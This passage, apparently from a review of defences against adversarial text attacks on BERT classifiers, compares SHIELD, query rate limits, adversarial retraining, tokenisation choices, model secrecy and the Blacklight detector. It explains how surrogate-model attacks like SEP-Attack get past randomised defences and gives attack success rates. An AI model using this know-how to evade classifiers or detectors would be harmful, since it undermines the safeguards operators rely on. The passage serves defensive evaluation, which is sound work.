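Against SHIELD, SEP-Attack still succeeded on 47.1% of AG News items and 97.9% of IMDB reviews. It searches on surrogate models, so SHIELD's changing answers can't mislead the search. SHIELD also did little on AG News against the attacks that query the target directly, and HQA-Attack succeeded more often than it had against the undefended model. The defended model was also less accurate on unaltered texts. It scored 88.0% on both datasets, while ordinary BERT scored 93.0% on AG News and 90.9% on IMDB. The study doesn't explain why SHIELD did so much worse here than in its original tests.

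### Rate limits, retraining and unusual tokenisation

There is good evidence that query limits weaken attacks that search by querying the target model. TextFooler fooled BERT on about 87% of MR sentences without a limit, 47% with a limit of 100 queries, and 14% with a limit of 50, although these figures come from three different studies.

Ordinary rate limits are far too high to have this effect. In 2019, Google's image service allowed each user 1,800 queries a minute. At that rate, the 1,134 queries that TextFooler needed for an average IMDB review would take 38 seconds. A limit of ten near-identical texts a day would stretch the same attack to almost four months, although SEP-Attack could still send its ten texts in one day. To enforce this limit, the service would have to recognise near-identical texts, which is already a simple form of stateful detection.

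Retraining on adversarial examples gives mixed results. In *SEP-Attack*, training BERT on examples from HotFlip helped much less on IMDB than on AG News. It lowered the main attack's success rate on IMDB only from 99.1% to 85.4%. The model's accuracy on unaltered texts fell by just over one percentage point.

Retraining on the same data with a new random seed might also help, because some of the texts an attacker has collected would no longer fool the classifier. Other texts would fool the new model, however, so it is unclear how much an operator would gain from retraining regularly.

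The evidence for unusual tokenisation is also indirect. Yuan and colleagues found that differences in tokenisation reduced transfer more than any other difference they measured, so an operator could choose a model that splits text differently from the popular public ones. But they compared existing models and didn't test tokenisation as a defence. The operator might have to give up the accuracy of public pretrained models, and an attacker could still search for an attack by querying the target directly. HotFlip showed that reading text character by character doesn't protect a model by itself.

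### How much is secrecy worth?

Some argue that hiding a model's architecture protects it by making attacks take more effort. The results of He and colleagues support this view, because fewer adversarial examples transferred when the attacker's copy was a different size of BERT from the target model.

Guessing the wrong model size makes little difference to an attacker with many texts. They would need to send an average of 2.7 texts per success instead of 2.1 against BERT-base, and 2.3 instead of 1.7 against BERT-large. Keeping the model secret hinders an attacker more if they need one particular text to get through. It also hinders them more if they guess a completely different type of model, but they can reduce that risk by practising on several types at once.

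The opposing view is that researchers should judge a defence as if the attacker knew how it worked. Cryptographers follow a similar rule, Kerckhoffs's principle, under which a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. Li and colleagues tested Blacklight against simulated attackers who knew all its settings except the salt. The service can replace the salt every day with almost no effort, whereas replacing an architecture means training and testing a new model.

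The Blacklight paper also simulates attackers who could learn as much from each query as they would from the model's gradients. Blacklight detected 81% of the attacks that needed about three queries on average and all of those that needed about six.

Even these tests had to keep the classifier's weights secret, because an attacker who has the weights can do the whole search on their own computer and send only the finished text. A stateful detector then has no probing queries to detect. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their defence fails if the attacker obtains the weights, and query limits and label-only answers have the same weakness. All these defences can still work when the attacker knows their design, provided the weights stay secret.

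With that exception, the stricter view is the better rule for testing. SHIELD did well against attacks that assume a fixed model, but an attack that hardly used its answers got past it. An operator can still keep the architecture secret, since this takes almost no effort, but an attacker may guess it without the operator finding out.
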